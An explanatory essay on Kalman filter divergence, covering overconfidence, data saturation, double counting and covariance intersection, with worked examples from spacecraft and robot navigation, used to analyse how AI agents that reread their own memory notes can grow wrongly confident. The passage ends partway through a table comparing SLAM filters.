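# Filter divergence and AI agents that update beliefs from their own memory

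## What a filter does, and how an agent's written memory resembles one

Many AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results, keep written notes between sessions. Suppose such an agent has to collect exchange rates from an online service. On Monday the service times out three times because the agent has sent too many requests in an hour, and the agent writes the note "rates service is broken, use the saved file". On Tuesday it reads the note, skips the service, takes last week's rates from the file and finishes its report without problems. It then adds a second note saying that the saved file is reliable. By Wednesday the agent has two notes that favor the file, but it hasn't tested the service since Monday. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) and *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both illustrate "self-reinforcing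 error" with a similar case, in which an agent wrongly gives up on a software interface.

A filter is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of something it cannot observe directly, along with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. It revises both whenever a measurement arrives. Aircraft, spacecraft and submarines use filters to navigate. Filters sometimes diverge, meaning the uncertainty figure stays small while the true error grows, and new measurements stop having much effect. Engineers have worked on the causes and cures for decades. Whether their work helps with the related failure in agents depends on how closely an agent's note-taking matches a filter's update.

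### The Kalman filter in one variable

The best-known filter takes its name from Rudolf Kálmán, who published it in 1960. In the simplest case the unknown quantity, called the state, is a single number such as the temperature of a room. The filter carries two numbers from step to step: the estimate *m*, and the reported variance *P*, which is the filter's own figure for the expected squared error of *m*. Two further numbers describe the situation. *Q* is the process noise, the amount of random change in the state that the model assumes between measurements, and *R* is the variance of the error in a measurement. When a measurement *z* arrives, the filter goes through five steps, given here in the one-variable form that Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, use for their worked example:

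1. Prediction: *m′* = *m* and *P′* = *P* + *Q*. The estimate stays where it was and the uncertainty grows a little.
2. Innovation: *d* = *z* − *m′*, the difference between the measurement and its predicted value.
3. Gain: *K* = *P′* / (*P′* + *R*), a weight between 0 and 1.
4. New estimate: *m* = *m′* + *K* × *d*.
5. New reported variance: *P* = (1 − *K*) × *P′*.

Then the cycle starts again from the new *m* and *P*. For a moving vehicle, the prediction step would also shift the estimate according to the known speed. With several unknowns, *P* becomes a covariance matrix. The logic is the same in both cases.

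Say the filter predicts 20 degrees with a variance of 1, and a thermometer whose errors also have variance 1 shows 22. The innovation is 2 and the gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The estimate moves to 21 and the reported variance falls to 1/2. If the model assumes the temperature doesn't change (*Q* = 0), a second reading of the same quality gets a gain of 1/3 and lowers the variance to 1/3, and the tenth gets a gain of only 1/11.

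*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) derives this gain by treating the prediction and the measurement as two estimates of the same thing. If the measurement gets weight *a* and the prediction gets 1 − *a*, the blend has variance (1 − *a*)²*P′* + *a*²*R*, which is smallest when *a* equals the gain above. For example, if both variances are 1, equal weights give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, whereas a weight of 0.9 on the measurement gives 0.82. Contrary to a common belief, the derivation does not require bell-shaped errors, but the error in the measurement must be uncorrelated with the error in the prediction.

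Pei and colleagues also prove that combining measurements one at a time into a running estimate gives exactly the same answer as keeping them all and combining them at the end. The filter can therefore discard each measurement after using it without losing anything, which matters a good deal for the comparison with agents.

Welch and Bishop simulated fifty noisy readings of a constant voltage. The reported variance started at 1 and fell to a few ten-thousandths, by which point each new reading carried a weight of two or three percent. For a quantity that really is constant, that is as it should be. They then reran the same readings with wrong values of *R*. With *R* a hundred times too large the estimate crept towards the truth, and with *R* a hundred times too small it jumped about after every reading. They add that a starting variance of zero would pin the estimate to its first guess for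 good. (Strictly, that needs *Q* to be zero as well. With the tiny process noise of their simulation the gain would start near 0.001 and climb, and after fifty readings the estimate would have covered roughly 60 percent of the distance to the true value.)

In the five steps, *z* enters only the innovation and the new estimate. The gain and the reported variance depend only on *P*, *Q* and *R*, so an engineer could compute the whole sequence of variances before taking any measurements. The reported variance therefore follows from the model, and it can shrink as computed even if the model is wrong.

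### The memory loop of an agent

A language model retains nothing from earlier calls except what its prompt contains. An agent therefore uses a memory store, a text file or database that it writes to and reads from across tasks or sessions. Du writes this loop as two equations. In the first, the agent's action depends on its current input, its goals and whatever it retrieves from the store. In the second, the next version of the store depends on the current version, the input, the action and the feedback that followed. In the exchange-rate example, the agent calls the service, observes a timeout and writes a note. A day later it retrieves the note, reasons from it and writes again.

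The mechanism for an agent's written memory can be very simple. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a directory of files and six commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. When a developer switches the feature on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to the model's prompt to check the memory directory before doing anything else, and to record status, progress and thoughts while working, on the assumption that the model could lose its working context at any moment.

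The likeness to a filter has a formal basis. Du, like Liao and colleagues, models the agent as a decision-maker in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for acting on noisy, incomplete information about the state of the world. The ideal decision-maker in that framework maintains a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state given everything seen and done so far. A Kalman filter computes the exact belief state when the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. In both accounts, an agent's memory store serves as an approximate belief state. Du calls the agent's updating analogous to the classical kind, "albeit messier".

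### What the store holds, and what happens to old entries

A raw episode is an unedited record of what an agent did and observed, such as the call, the time and the error message. A consolidated lesson is a rule or summary that a model writes from raw episodes or earlier lessons. In an example from Du, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses the three events into a standing preference for day/month/year. The distinction comes from psychology, which separates memory for events from memory for facts. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey that uses the same vocabulary, warns against treating that vocabulary as evidence that language models remember the way people do.

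Consolidation saves space and carries experience over to new tasks, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, describe each round of it as a lossy rewrite, in which details drop out and a rule can lose the conditions under which it held. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey covering 435 works, add that the usual methods also discard where a fact came from, which the agent would need if someone later challenged the fact. They also observe that an episode and a lesson are often the same kind of text entry with a different tag. A Kalman filter can discard its raw data because, if its model is right, two numbers hold everything in the data that bears on the estimate, but there is no comparable guarantee for a one-sentence summary of three timeouts.

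Stores also differ in what can happen to an entry after the agent writes it. In an append-only store, the agent adds records but never removes any, so true and false records alike stay for good. Later records can only dilute a false one. For example, a single false entry makes up a tenth of a store of ten entries, but only a hundredth once the store has grown to a hundred. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, show that the false share of such a store has a ceiling just below 1 (0.9938 in their experimental set-up).

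Other stores let the agent edit entries in place, as Anthropic's memory tool does. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, list the operations as add, update, delete and retrieve. An edit can remove an error, which is impossible in an append-only store, but it can also remove something true. Lam and colleagues therefore propose pairing an editable store with an append-only log of raw observations, so that the agent can check one against the other. In the feature documented in Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads an existing store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new, reorganised store. The old store is left unchanged, so a developer can discard the new one.

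An editable store is closer to a filter because it holds one current value and overwrites it. An append-only store is closer to the alternative that Pei and colleagues considered, which keeps every measurement and recombines them all whenever a new one arrives. The two procedures give identical answers for the Kalman filter. There is no reason to expect the same for agents, and the choice of store does matter for them.

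### The correspondence and its weak points

| In a filter | In an agent | Where it sits in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Note | Text in the memory store |
| Measurement | Observation | Tool results, error messages, a user's replies |
| Gain | Readiness to revise | Only in behaviour, when a note and an observation conflict |
| Reported variance | Stated confidence | Words such as "probably" or "always", if the note has any |

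An estimate corresponds fairly well to a note, and a measurement to an observation. The other two pairs match less well, because most memory stores hold no variance. The command that creates a file in Anthropic's tool takes a location and some text but has no field for confidence, though the model can write its doubts into the text. Liao and colleagues argue that existing systems generally store a point estimate, the single most likely conclusion, and drop the alternatives along with their probabilities. For example, a busy service is about as likely to time out as a dead one, so three timeouts should barely change the odds between those explanations, but the note "rates service is broken" leaves out both the busy-service explanation and the odds. A filter also uses its reported variance to determine the gain, while an agent has no formula for how readily it revises a belief. That depends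 on how the model responds when it reads an old note beside a new result, which an outsider can measure only by experiment.

Notes are also written in language, which can't be averaged like numbers. A filter can move an estimate of 20 a quarter of the way towards 22. A model could soften "the service is broken" to "the service sometimes fails", but this isn't automatic, and no rule sets how far to soften. Liao and colleagues point out that an ordinary correction replaces one flat conclusion with its opposite, and that the next passing error can reverse it again. In filter terms, such an agent has a gain of either 0 or 1. Text can also change just by being rewritten, unlike a number that a filter copies from one step to the next. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a user likes mildly spicy food, but a few rounds of summarising turn this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent suggests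 ghost pepper wings.

Like an agent that rereads its notes, a filter feeds its own output back into itself at every step. Its arithmetic protects it by keeping the carried estimate separate from the new measurement, *z*, which in normal use only an instrument supplies. An agent's notes and fresh observations arrive as text in the same prompt, and the agent stores its conclusions beside what it actually saw. The agent can then double count, treating information already in its notes as new and independent evidence. Lam and colleagues describe the agent in an unrestricted design as both the only author and the only checker of its knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about lessons.

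How visible the authorship remains depends partly on the software. In an experiment from *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents made unsafe decisions using a fact that a newer record had replaced, and the experimenters put those decisions back into the store of a memory system called Graphiti. When they wrote the decisions in directly, skipping Graphiti's intake step, the store kept them as ordinary current records with no mark in all 356 runs. When the decisions went through intake, which is closer to real use, Graphiti kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded.

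The most serious mismatch seems to be that an agent chooses what to observe, partly based on its notes, whereas a filter receives measurements whatever its current estimate is. Even a filter that has diverged, with a gain close to zero, still receives each thermometer reading, so an engineer can compare the reading with the prediction and see that something is wrong. Liao and colleagues explain that an agent with "API X failed" in its store becomes less likely to try the interface again, so it misses the observations that could contradict the note. The exchange-rate service may have recovered by Monday afternoon, but an agent that has stopped calling it won't find out, and its log will contain no failed prediction.

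## How an estimate can grow more confident while it gets worse

Even with a steady supply of measurements, a filter's error can grow for as long as the filter runs, while the uncertainty it reports keeps falling. *Optimal Filtering*, a graduate textbook (Anderson and Moore, 1979), distinguishes between the reported variance, which the filter computes from its designer's model, and the actual error variance, which is measured against the real system and may differ because the model may not match that system. Divergence exists when the reported variance stays bounded while the actual error variance becomes very large relative to it, or grows without limit. The book calls this a qualitative concept and gives no ratio at which divergence begins.

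A linear filter can grow more confident while its estimate gets worse because it computes its reported variance from its assumed model, so surprising readings cannot raise that variance. After a hundred readings that each land fifty units from their predicted values, the filter reports the same variance as it would if every reading had landed close. Anderson and Moore observe that no set of measurements reduces the uncertainty more than any other.

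### A filter that assumes a constant state

Anderson and Moore give an example small enough to work through by hand. The filter starts with a guess whose error has variance 1, and each measurement also has an error of variance 1. The designer assumes that the state never changes, so the process noise in the model is zero. In reality the state takes a random step between measurements, with mean zero and variance *q*. (Their example has *q* = 1, but smaller values are worth looking at too.)

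The gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as they were for the thermometer in the previous section. The estimate after *n* measurements is therefore the plain average of *n* + 1 numbers, the starting guess and the *n* readings. The filter's reported variance is 1/(*n* + 1).

The actual error has two sources:

1. The starting guess and the readings all contain noise. Each of these *n* + 1 independent errors has variance 1 and enters the average with weight 1/(*n* + 1), so together they contribute (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1)² = 1/(*n* + 1). The filter's model covers this part correctly.
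2. The state has moved. Consider the step just before reading number *i*. Every number the filter took in before that step is now out of date by the size of the step, and there are *i* such numbers (the starting guess and *i* − 1 readings). The average therefore misses the current state by *i*/(*n* + 1) times the step, which contributes a variance of *q* × *i*²/(*n* + 1)².

The steps are independent, so their variances add. They run from *i* = 2 to *i* = *n*, because the starting guess refers to the state at the first reading. The squares from 1 to *n*² sum to *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6, and subtracting the missing first term gives:

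actual error variance = 1/(*n* + 1) + *q* × [*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6 − 1] / (*n* + 1)²

For large *n* the second term is close to *qn*/3, so the actual error variance grows in proportion to the number of measurements.

| Readings | Reported variance | Actual, *q* = 0.01 | Actual, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.34 | 33.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 3.3 | 333 |

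With *q* = 1, an estimate that uses only the latest reading has an error variance of 1, and the filter does worse than that from the third reading onwards. A filter with the correct *q* in its model would settle at about 0.62.

The column for *q* = 0.01 is more worrying, I think most engineers would agree, because the fault is so hard to see.

Its steps are typically a tenth of the size of a measurement error, so no single reading reveals them. The actual variance falls at first, to about 0.11 after sixteen readings, and then starts to rise. In a test that stopped there, the filter would look nearly as accurate as one with the correct model, whose variance settles at 0.095. By the hundredth reading, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is 0.58, about six times the stated 0.10. After roughly 300 readings, a single new measurement would be more accurate than the filter's estimate.

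### Steady drift and biased instruments

The same filter also diverges if the state moves by a constant amount *e* between readings, which Anderson and Moore give as their second case. The weights from the derivation above give an error of *e* × (2 + 3 + … + *n*)/(*n* + 1), which is close to *en*/2. The average of a steadily rising series lies near its midpoint, so the estimate always trails the state by about half the distance the state has moved. With *e* = 0.1, it trails by 5.0 after a hundred readings, compared with a typical error of 0.58 for random steps of the same size, which partly cancel each other. The expected squared error grows with the square of *n*.

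A constant error in the instrument does less damage. If the state is constant but the instrument always reads 0.5 too high, the estimate settles 0.5 above the truth. The reported variance still shrinks toward zero, so the filter is badly overconfident, but its error is bounded. In *Suboptimal Filtering Part 2*, a report on computing spacecraft orbits for NASA, Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues (1968) state more generally that errors in the model of the motion matter more as data accumulate, while errors in the model of the measurements are bounded and tend to matter less. They add that over a short stretch of orbit, a suitable choice of starting position and velocity compensates for most of the error in the model, so the fit fails only over longer stretches.

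Keeping all the raw data does not solve the problem. Jazwinski and colleagues argue that weighted least squares, which fits a whole batch of measurements at once, should have the same problem because it is equivalent to the filter. They suggest that engineers had rarely written about this because they dropped old batches by hand whenever the fit got worse. An archive of readings lets someone refit the data with a better model, but refitting it with the old model repeats the old mistake. An agent with append-only memory could plausibly have the same problem if it rereads every record under the same wrong assumption.

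### Data saturation and learning the wrong state

Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees for a hundred readings, then someone turns up the heating and the room stays at 30. The constant-state filter gives the next reading a weight of 1/102, which moves the estimate by less than a tenth of a degree. Ignoring measurement noise, the estimate reaches only 25 degrees after a hundred readings at the new temperature, yet the filter then reports a typical error of 0.07 degrees. The estimate needs 909 readings at 30 degrees to come within one degree of the true temperature. For the first hundred of those readings, the innovation is at least five times the typical measurement error. An engineer could notice such large innovations, but their size does not affect the gain.

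This is data saturation, where the gain has fallen so low that new measurements hardly change the estimate. Anderson and Moore treat a gain that tends to zero as a sign of divergence, but not proof. A vanishing gain is correct for a voltage that really is constant, like the one Welch and Bishop simulated. Divergence can also occur without saturation.

In the heating example the estimate eventually reaches the true value, but if the gain falls faster, the estimate can stay wrong permanently. This can happen in a room where a thermostat halves any deviation from the set temperature between readings, while people opening windows add random disturbances of variance 1. The filter's model includes the thermostat but not the windows. With the same starting variances as before, its gains are 0.50, 0.11 and 0.03, and each later gain is about a quarter of the one before. Its estimate of the deviation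 soon settles at zero, while the real deviation keeps varying with a variance of 4/3. Anderson and Moore describe a filter whose estimate settles far from the real state as having "learned the wrong state".

### When the error stays bounded

The thermostat filter and the constant-state filter both become overconfident, but only the second has an error that grows without limit. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a linear recursion for the actual error variance when the assumed dynamics and noise figures are wrong. For the constant-state filter, where *A* is the actual error variance and *K* is the gain, the recursion comes down to:

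new *A* = (1 − *K*)² × (*A* + *q*) + *K*² × *R*

The gain *K* comes from the filter's model, while *q* and *R* describe the real system. At each reading, the variance of the old error is multiplied by (1 − *K*)², and the new step and measurement add fresh error. Price showed that the actual variance stays bounded if the old error shrinks to zero when nothing is added (asymptotic stability) and the fresh error is bounded.

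The constant-state filter's fresh error is bounded, but the filter removes old error more and more slowly. As *K* falls, (1 − *K*)², the fraction of old error variance left after each reading, approaches 1. An error present after reading 100 takes until reading 201 to halve, and one present after reading 1,000 takes until reading 2,001. Steps arrive at a constant rate but fade ever more slowly, so they accumulate. If the gain never fell below 0.1, each reading would remove at least 19 percent of the old error variance, and the total would level off.

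Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, proved that under certain conditions the mean squared error becomes unbounded with time, and used a one-variable system to demonstrate both "true" and "apparent" divergence. True divergence usually means that the actual error grows without limit, as in the constant-state example. Apparent divergence usually means that the actual error levels off well above the error the filter reports, as with the thermostat. The distinction matters in practice because a bounded error may be tolerable even when the filter understates it.

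Fitzgerald also showed that assuming more process noise may or may not correct the divergence. It could fail, for example, if the real state keeps accelerating and the filter's model contains only random steps. The extra process noise keeps the gain from approaching zero, but the estimate still lags by an amount proportional to the state's speed, and since the speed has no limit, the error keeps growing.

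### What makes divergence likely

Anderson and Moore associate divergence with three conditions, which the examples above illustrate. The first is low or zero assumed process noise, which lets the gain fall towards zero. The second is a system in which disturbances do not fade, unlike the thermostat, which removes half of each one by the next reading. The third is bias, which pushes the error in the same direction every time. Anderson and Moore add that divergence seems to come from modelling errors more often than from errors in computation.

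A designer who is unsure of the noise figures can at least choose which way to err. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters* (Nishimura, 1970), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), shows that if the filter assumes at least as much initial uncertainty, process noise and measurement noise as really exist, the actual error variance never exceeds the reported one. If it assumes no more of each than really exists, the reported variance never exceeds the actual one. The constant-state filter falls under this second case, because its only wrong figure is the process noise, which it sets too low. The theorem does not show how far apart the two variances are.

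The guarantee holds only if the equations for the motion and the measurements are correct. According to Anderson and Moore, if any part of the model may be wrong, bounding the error almost always requires the influence of the real system's past to decay exponentially. They call this a severe constraint. A coasting spacecraft does not satisfy it, because a small error in its speed produces a position error that keeps growing.

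### Evidence from spacecraft navigation

Nishimura tested the theory on a simulated spacecraft moving in a straight line at constant speed, with noisy measurements of its distance. When the filter's assumed initial variance for the speed was ten times the true value, or half of it, the actual variance of the position overshot significantly. Nishimura calls optimistic assumptions "especially dangerous" because they keep the filter from having a proper gain early on, when its estimate most needs correcting. Overly cautious assumptions also did harm, often leaving the variance well above the optimum at the end of the run. In a second simulation, which used Doppler measurements of speed, wrong assumptions about measurement noise did little harm. Wrong assumptions about the spacecraft's random acceleration did considerably more, which fits the distinction Jazwinski and colleagues draw between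 errors in the motion and errors in the instruments.

The starkest figures come from a paper by three IBM engineers, Toda, Schlee and Obsharsky, in *Collection of Technical Papers on Guidance and Control* (1967), from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. They simulated a spacecraft in a circular orbit 160 nautical miles up that found its position by sighting known landmarks through a telescope. After each run they compared the filter's estimate of its position error with the actual distance between the true and estimated positions. The table shows the results after three orbits, for the combination of starting errors that made the filter slowest to converge.

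| Starting error in each direction (feet) | Filter's own error figure (feet) | Actual error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 263 | 1,329 |
| 35,000 | 263 | 2,178 |
| 40,000 | 263 | 3,727 |
| 45,000 | 263 | 7,347 |
| 50,000 | 263 | 21,700 |
| 55,000 | 263 | 88,968 |

After processing three orbits of sightings in the last run, the filter was about as far from the truth as when it started (55,000 feet in each of three directions, or about 95,000 feet in total). Yet it estimated its error at 263 feet, the same as in the best run. The engineers could see the difference only because they had generated the true orbit themselves.

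The simulated filter had the correct noise figures for its starting errors and its instruments, so the error came from how it handled the equations. Orbits follow curved equations, and the filter approximates them with straight lines drawn around its current estimate. When the estimate is far off, the lines have the wrong slopes, but the calculated variance still shrinks with each sighting as if the slopes were right. The AIAA paper quotes an earlier diagnosis by Denham and Pines, who thought the main harm came from the inaccurate variance, which spoils the handling of later data, rather than from the immediate effect on the estimate.

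Better instruments made this problem worse, because a precise measurement sharply cuts the reported variance, and later measurements then do less to correct a bad start. The landmark system, with pointing errors of 40 seconds of arc, was the most accurate of the five that the engineers compared. They put the largest starting error it could recover from at 35,000 feet. A system with a horizon sensor, whose errors were nine times larger, recovered from a start 1,000 miles off along the orbit, though only to within about 20,000 feet after three orbits.

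Filters that had converged could also fail later. In simulations of sixteen orbits, the most accurate landmark system began to diverge after about eight, and two other landmark systems after about twelve. The equations of motion were correct in these runs, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic caused the filters to diverge. The two less accurate systems, which used a horizon sensor without landmarks, showed no tendency to diverge. According to the AIAA paper, Schlee, Standish and Toda had described late divergence earlier in 1967 and traced it to both rounding and errors in the assumed model. In *Adaptive filtering*, Jazwinski (1969) set out to prevent divergence that engineers had observed outside simulations, when they applied the Kalman filter to orbit determination.

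*Decoupled Kalman Filters for Phased Array Radar Tracking* (Daum and Fitzgerald, 1983) explains why small errors can do great damage late in a run. A filter that tracks both position and speed holds a matrix of variances, and the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest sets an upper limit on how much rounding and similar errors can be magnified. If the model has no process noise, all the variances shrink towards zero but at different rates, so the ratio grows without limit. In the radars they studied, it grew with the square of the tracking time and could easily reach ten million. The filter therefore becomes more vulnerable to small errors as its stated accuracy improves. Including some process noise in the model was already standard practice, but Daum and Fitzgerald warn that this is often not enough on its own.

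## What happens when an estimate is counted again as evidence

The filters in the previous section had wrong models, bad geometry or rounding errors, but every measurement they processed was new. A filter with a perfect model can still become overconfident if it counts some of its evidence more than once. Of the causes of overconfidence in filtering, this double counting most resembles an agent rereading its own notes.

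*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) states the assumption that observation errors are uncorrelated from one time to the next and independent of model errors. The probability of a series of observations is then the product of their separate probabilities, so a filter can process them one at a time. Counting an observation twice violates this assumption and makes its factor appear twice in the product.

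### Five rereadings

Suppose the only evidence about a room's constant temperature is one thermometer reading with an error variance of 1. The filter's estimate equals that reading, and its reported variance is correctly 1. Someone then feeds the estimate back in, labelled as an independent measurement with a variance of 1. The innovation is zero, so the estimate doesn't change, but the gain is 1/2, so the update cuts the reported variance to 1/2. Feeding the estimate back again, now labelled with a variance of 1/2, cuts it to 1/4.

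| Rereadings | Reported variance | Actual error variance | Weight of the next real measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/33 |

The right weight is 1/2 in every row. After five rereadings, a second real measurement lowers the actual error variance only to 0.94, instead of 0.5. The filter needs 32 new real measurements before they together weigh as much as the first reading. Nothing in the filter's log would look wrong during the rereadings, because an innovation of exactly zero looks like a perfect prediction.

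The variance halves each time because the filter takes in its latest estimate with the latest variance. If it instead took in the original reading five more times, always with variance 1, its variance would fall to 1/6 and it would give the next measurement a weight of 1/7. An agent that rereads one unchanged note is closer to this slower case, while an agent that rewrites the note in more confident terms after each reading is closer to the halving.

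New measurements don't necessarily correct the estimate. If the filter rereads its estimate once between real measurements, the gains for the second, third and fourth measurements are 1/3, 1/7 and 1/15. The first measurement then keeps about half of the total weight however many follow, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. After ten measurements the filter reports a variance of 0.001, but the actual variance is 0.33 and will stay there. Without the rereading, it would have reached 0.1. The model of the room is exactly right in this example, yet the filter has "learned the wrong state", in Anderson and Moore's phrase.

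Process noise limits the damage because the filter adds it to its variance after every rereading, but it helps less when the state moves slowly. If each step has variance 1, one rereading per cycle lowers the settled gain from 0.62 to 0.56, which hardly matters. If each step has variance 0.01, the gain falls from 0.095 to 0.019. The filter then computes a variance of 0.019, but the actual variance is 0.26. Without rereading, the actual variance would be 0.095. Double counting therefore does the most harm to beliefs about things that change slowly, which include many of the facts that agents write down, such as a user's preferences or the quirks of a tool.

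Many notes hold a yes-or-no claim instead of a number, and counting such a claim again as evidence squares its odds. Odds of 2 to 1 that a service is dead become 4 to 1 after one rereading, 16 to 1 after two and 256 to 1 after three. Language models don't do this multiplication, so the figures show only the direction of the effect. But an agent that copies an old conclusion from its store into a new note leaves two entries that look like separate findings.

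### Combining estimates that may overlap

Engineers ran into double counting in networks of sensors that pass estimates to one another. Julier and Uhlmann's patent *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components* gives an invented example from military intelligence. A node that analyses reconnaissance photographs reports an ambiguous feature. Another node, which estimates troop positions, sends out a low-confidence warning that the feature may be a tank battalion. The warning passes through several other nodes, changing form on the way, and reaches the photograph node. That node checks its pictures of the location, finds the same feature, and counts it as independent confirmation. It then reports a tank battalion with high confidence, although the only evidence is still the original ambiguous photograph, and the troop node calls for an aggressive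 response.

The two engineers had published a remedy, covariance intersection, in 1997. It combines two estimates safely when nobody knows how far their errors are correlated. For estimates *m*₁ and *m*₂ with reported variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the combined estimate *m* and its variance *P* are:

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*m* = *P* × [*ω* × *m*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*) × *m*₂/*P*₂]

*ω* lies between 0 and 1, and the usual choice is the value that makes *P* smallest. Replacing both *ω* and 1 − *ω* with 1 in the formula gives the ordinary rule for independent estimates.

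If the second estimate is a copy of the first, both terms contain the same variance and the weights add up to 1, so *P* equals *P*₁ whatever *ω* is. Counting the same estimate repeatedly under this rule therefore doesn't change the filter's confidence.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, point out that covariance intersection amounts to inflating the two variances, to *P*₁/*ω* and *P*₂/(1 − *ω*), and then combining the estimates as if they were independent. With *ω* = 1/2, a variance of 1 and its copy each become 2, and two independent estimates with variance 2 combine to give 1 again. The rule is safe because, for any errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ with weights *a* and *b*, (*ae*₁ + *be*₂)² never exceeds *a*²*e*₁²/*ω* + *b*²*e*₂²/(1 − *ω*), as the difference between them is a square. Averaged over many cases, the first expression is the actual error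 variance, and the second is at most the reported one. This holds for any correlation, provided the two original variances were not already too small.

Two estimates often share only some of their evidence. Suppose each combines one private reading with one shared reading, and every reading has variance 1. Each estimate then has variance 1/2. Together they draw on three separate readings, so the lowest possible variance is 1/3. The ordinary rule counts the shared reading twice, which gives a calculated variance of 1/4. Covariance intersection counts the shared reading once and each private reading as half, which gives 1/2.

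That last figure shows the rule's drawback, since combining the estimates has gained nothing. With a single unknown, 1/*P* is a weighted average of 1/*P*₁ and 1/*P*₂, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and the rule just keeps the better estimate. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, the variances are 1 and 4 and the rule discards the second estimate, whereas combining independent estimates would have given a variance of 0.8. A filter that treated all its measurements this way could never average out noise. Ten independent thermometer readings, each with variance 1, would leave the variance at 1 instead of 0.1.

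Covariance intersection does better when there are several unknowns. Say one sensor locates a car with variance 1 north–south and 4 east–west, and another with variance 4 north–south and 1 east–west. Covariance intersection gives 1.6 in each direction, which is better overall than either sensor but still twice the 0.8 that independence would justify. Forsling and colleagues report that no tighter guarantee is possible when the correlation is completely unknown. A better result requires some record of where the information came from.

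Even a partial record helps. Julier and Uhlmann recommend that a node use covariance intersection for estimates it receives from other nodes, and the ordinary Kalman update for its own measurements, which it knows to be independent. Their patent also covers a "split" version that divides each variance into a part known to be independent and a part that may be correlated, and applies covariance intersection only to the second. An agent could similarly give a fresh tool result full weight and treat an old note as already counted, but it would need to know which text came from a tool and which it wrote itself.

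Reconstructing the overlap afterwards is harder. Forsling and colleagues show that once a filter has carried shared information through a prediction step, process noise mixes with it, and no later step can cleanly separate the two. They also show that estimates can become correlated without any exchange of data. If two cars independently track a van and the van swerves, both predictions will be wrong in the same direction. Similarly, two notes that one language model writes about different events could have correlated errors because the same habits of interpretation went into both.

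In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a truck and a car approach a junction while tracking a van that is about to turn left. The truck and car repeatedly exchange estimates of the van's position and combine them. Under the ordinary rule, the car's estimate is fairly good at first. As the double counting accumulates, its reported uncertainty becomes too small, new measurements lose their weight, and the estimate overshoots the turn. The estimate doesn't overshoot when they use covariance intersection with the same random noise. This is a single run, though the researchers consider it typical.

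### Robots that gain false certainty about their heading

A filter's own output can also distort how it interprets new measurements. Robots that map an unknown place while locating themselves on the map have this problem. Their sensors measure only where landmarks lie relative to the robot. Rotating the entire map, robot included, would leave every reading unchanged, so the readings can't reveal the robot's absolute heading.

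Julier and Uhlmann's *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (2001) simulates a robot that stands still and repeatedly measures the distance and direction of one beacon about 120 metres away. The robot's heading starts with a typical error of 5 degrees, which should never change because the readings contain no information about the heading. In the simulation, however, the reported variance of the heading begins to fall at once and ends below 6 percent of its starting value, equivalent to a typical error of about 1.2 degrees.

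The false certainty arises because the filter approximates curved equations with straight lines. In a simplified version, let *b* be the beacon's sideways position, *φ* the heading and *d* the distance to the beacon. A reading of the beacon's direction fixes only the combination *b* − *dφ*, and more readings fix the same combination more precisely. But the filter has only an estimate of *d*, and it uses the latest one for each reading. If the estimate is 100 metres for one reading and 101 for the next, the filter has values for both *b* − 100*φ* and *b* − 101*φ*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *φ*, which neither reading measured. This extra information comes entirely from the change in the filter's estimate of *d*.

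Short tests can miss this. Julier and Uhlmann also simulated a robot driving in circles among five beacons. For the first 3,000 time steps, its errors stayed within the reported limits, but before step 5,000 the map had become inconsistent, with errors larger than the filter's variances allowed. They suspected that other researchers had overlooked the problem because most published runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which supplies the absolute heading that the other readings lack.

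Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis later extended the analysis from a stationary robot to a moving one in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*. Relative measurements can't determine the map's position along either of two axes or its rotation. They proved that the standard filter's equations generally leave only the two positions undetermined, so the filter gains "spurious information" about the rotation. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the assumed measurement noise, so increasing that noise, a common way to make a filter more cautious, doesn't remove the fault. Julier and Uhlmann had already found this for the stationary robot.

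The proposed fix is to stop updating the values used in the approximations. For these values, Huang and colleagues used the first estimate of each landmark's position, even after better ones became available, and the robot's position as predicted before each correction. They compared the filters in 100 simulated runs in which a robot drove ten loops past 20 landmarks. They measured consistency as the squared error divided by the reported variance. This ratio should average about 3 for the robot's three unknowns.

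| Filter | Consistency figure (3 is right) | Typical position error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, using the latest estimates | 12.79 | 0.98 |
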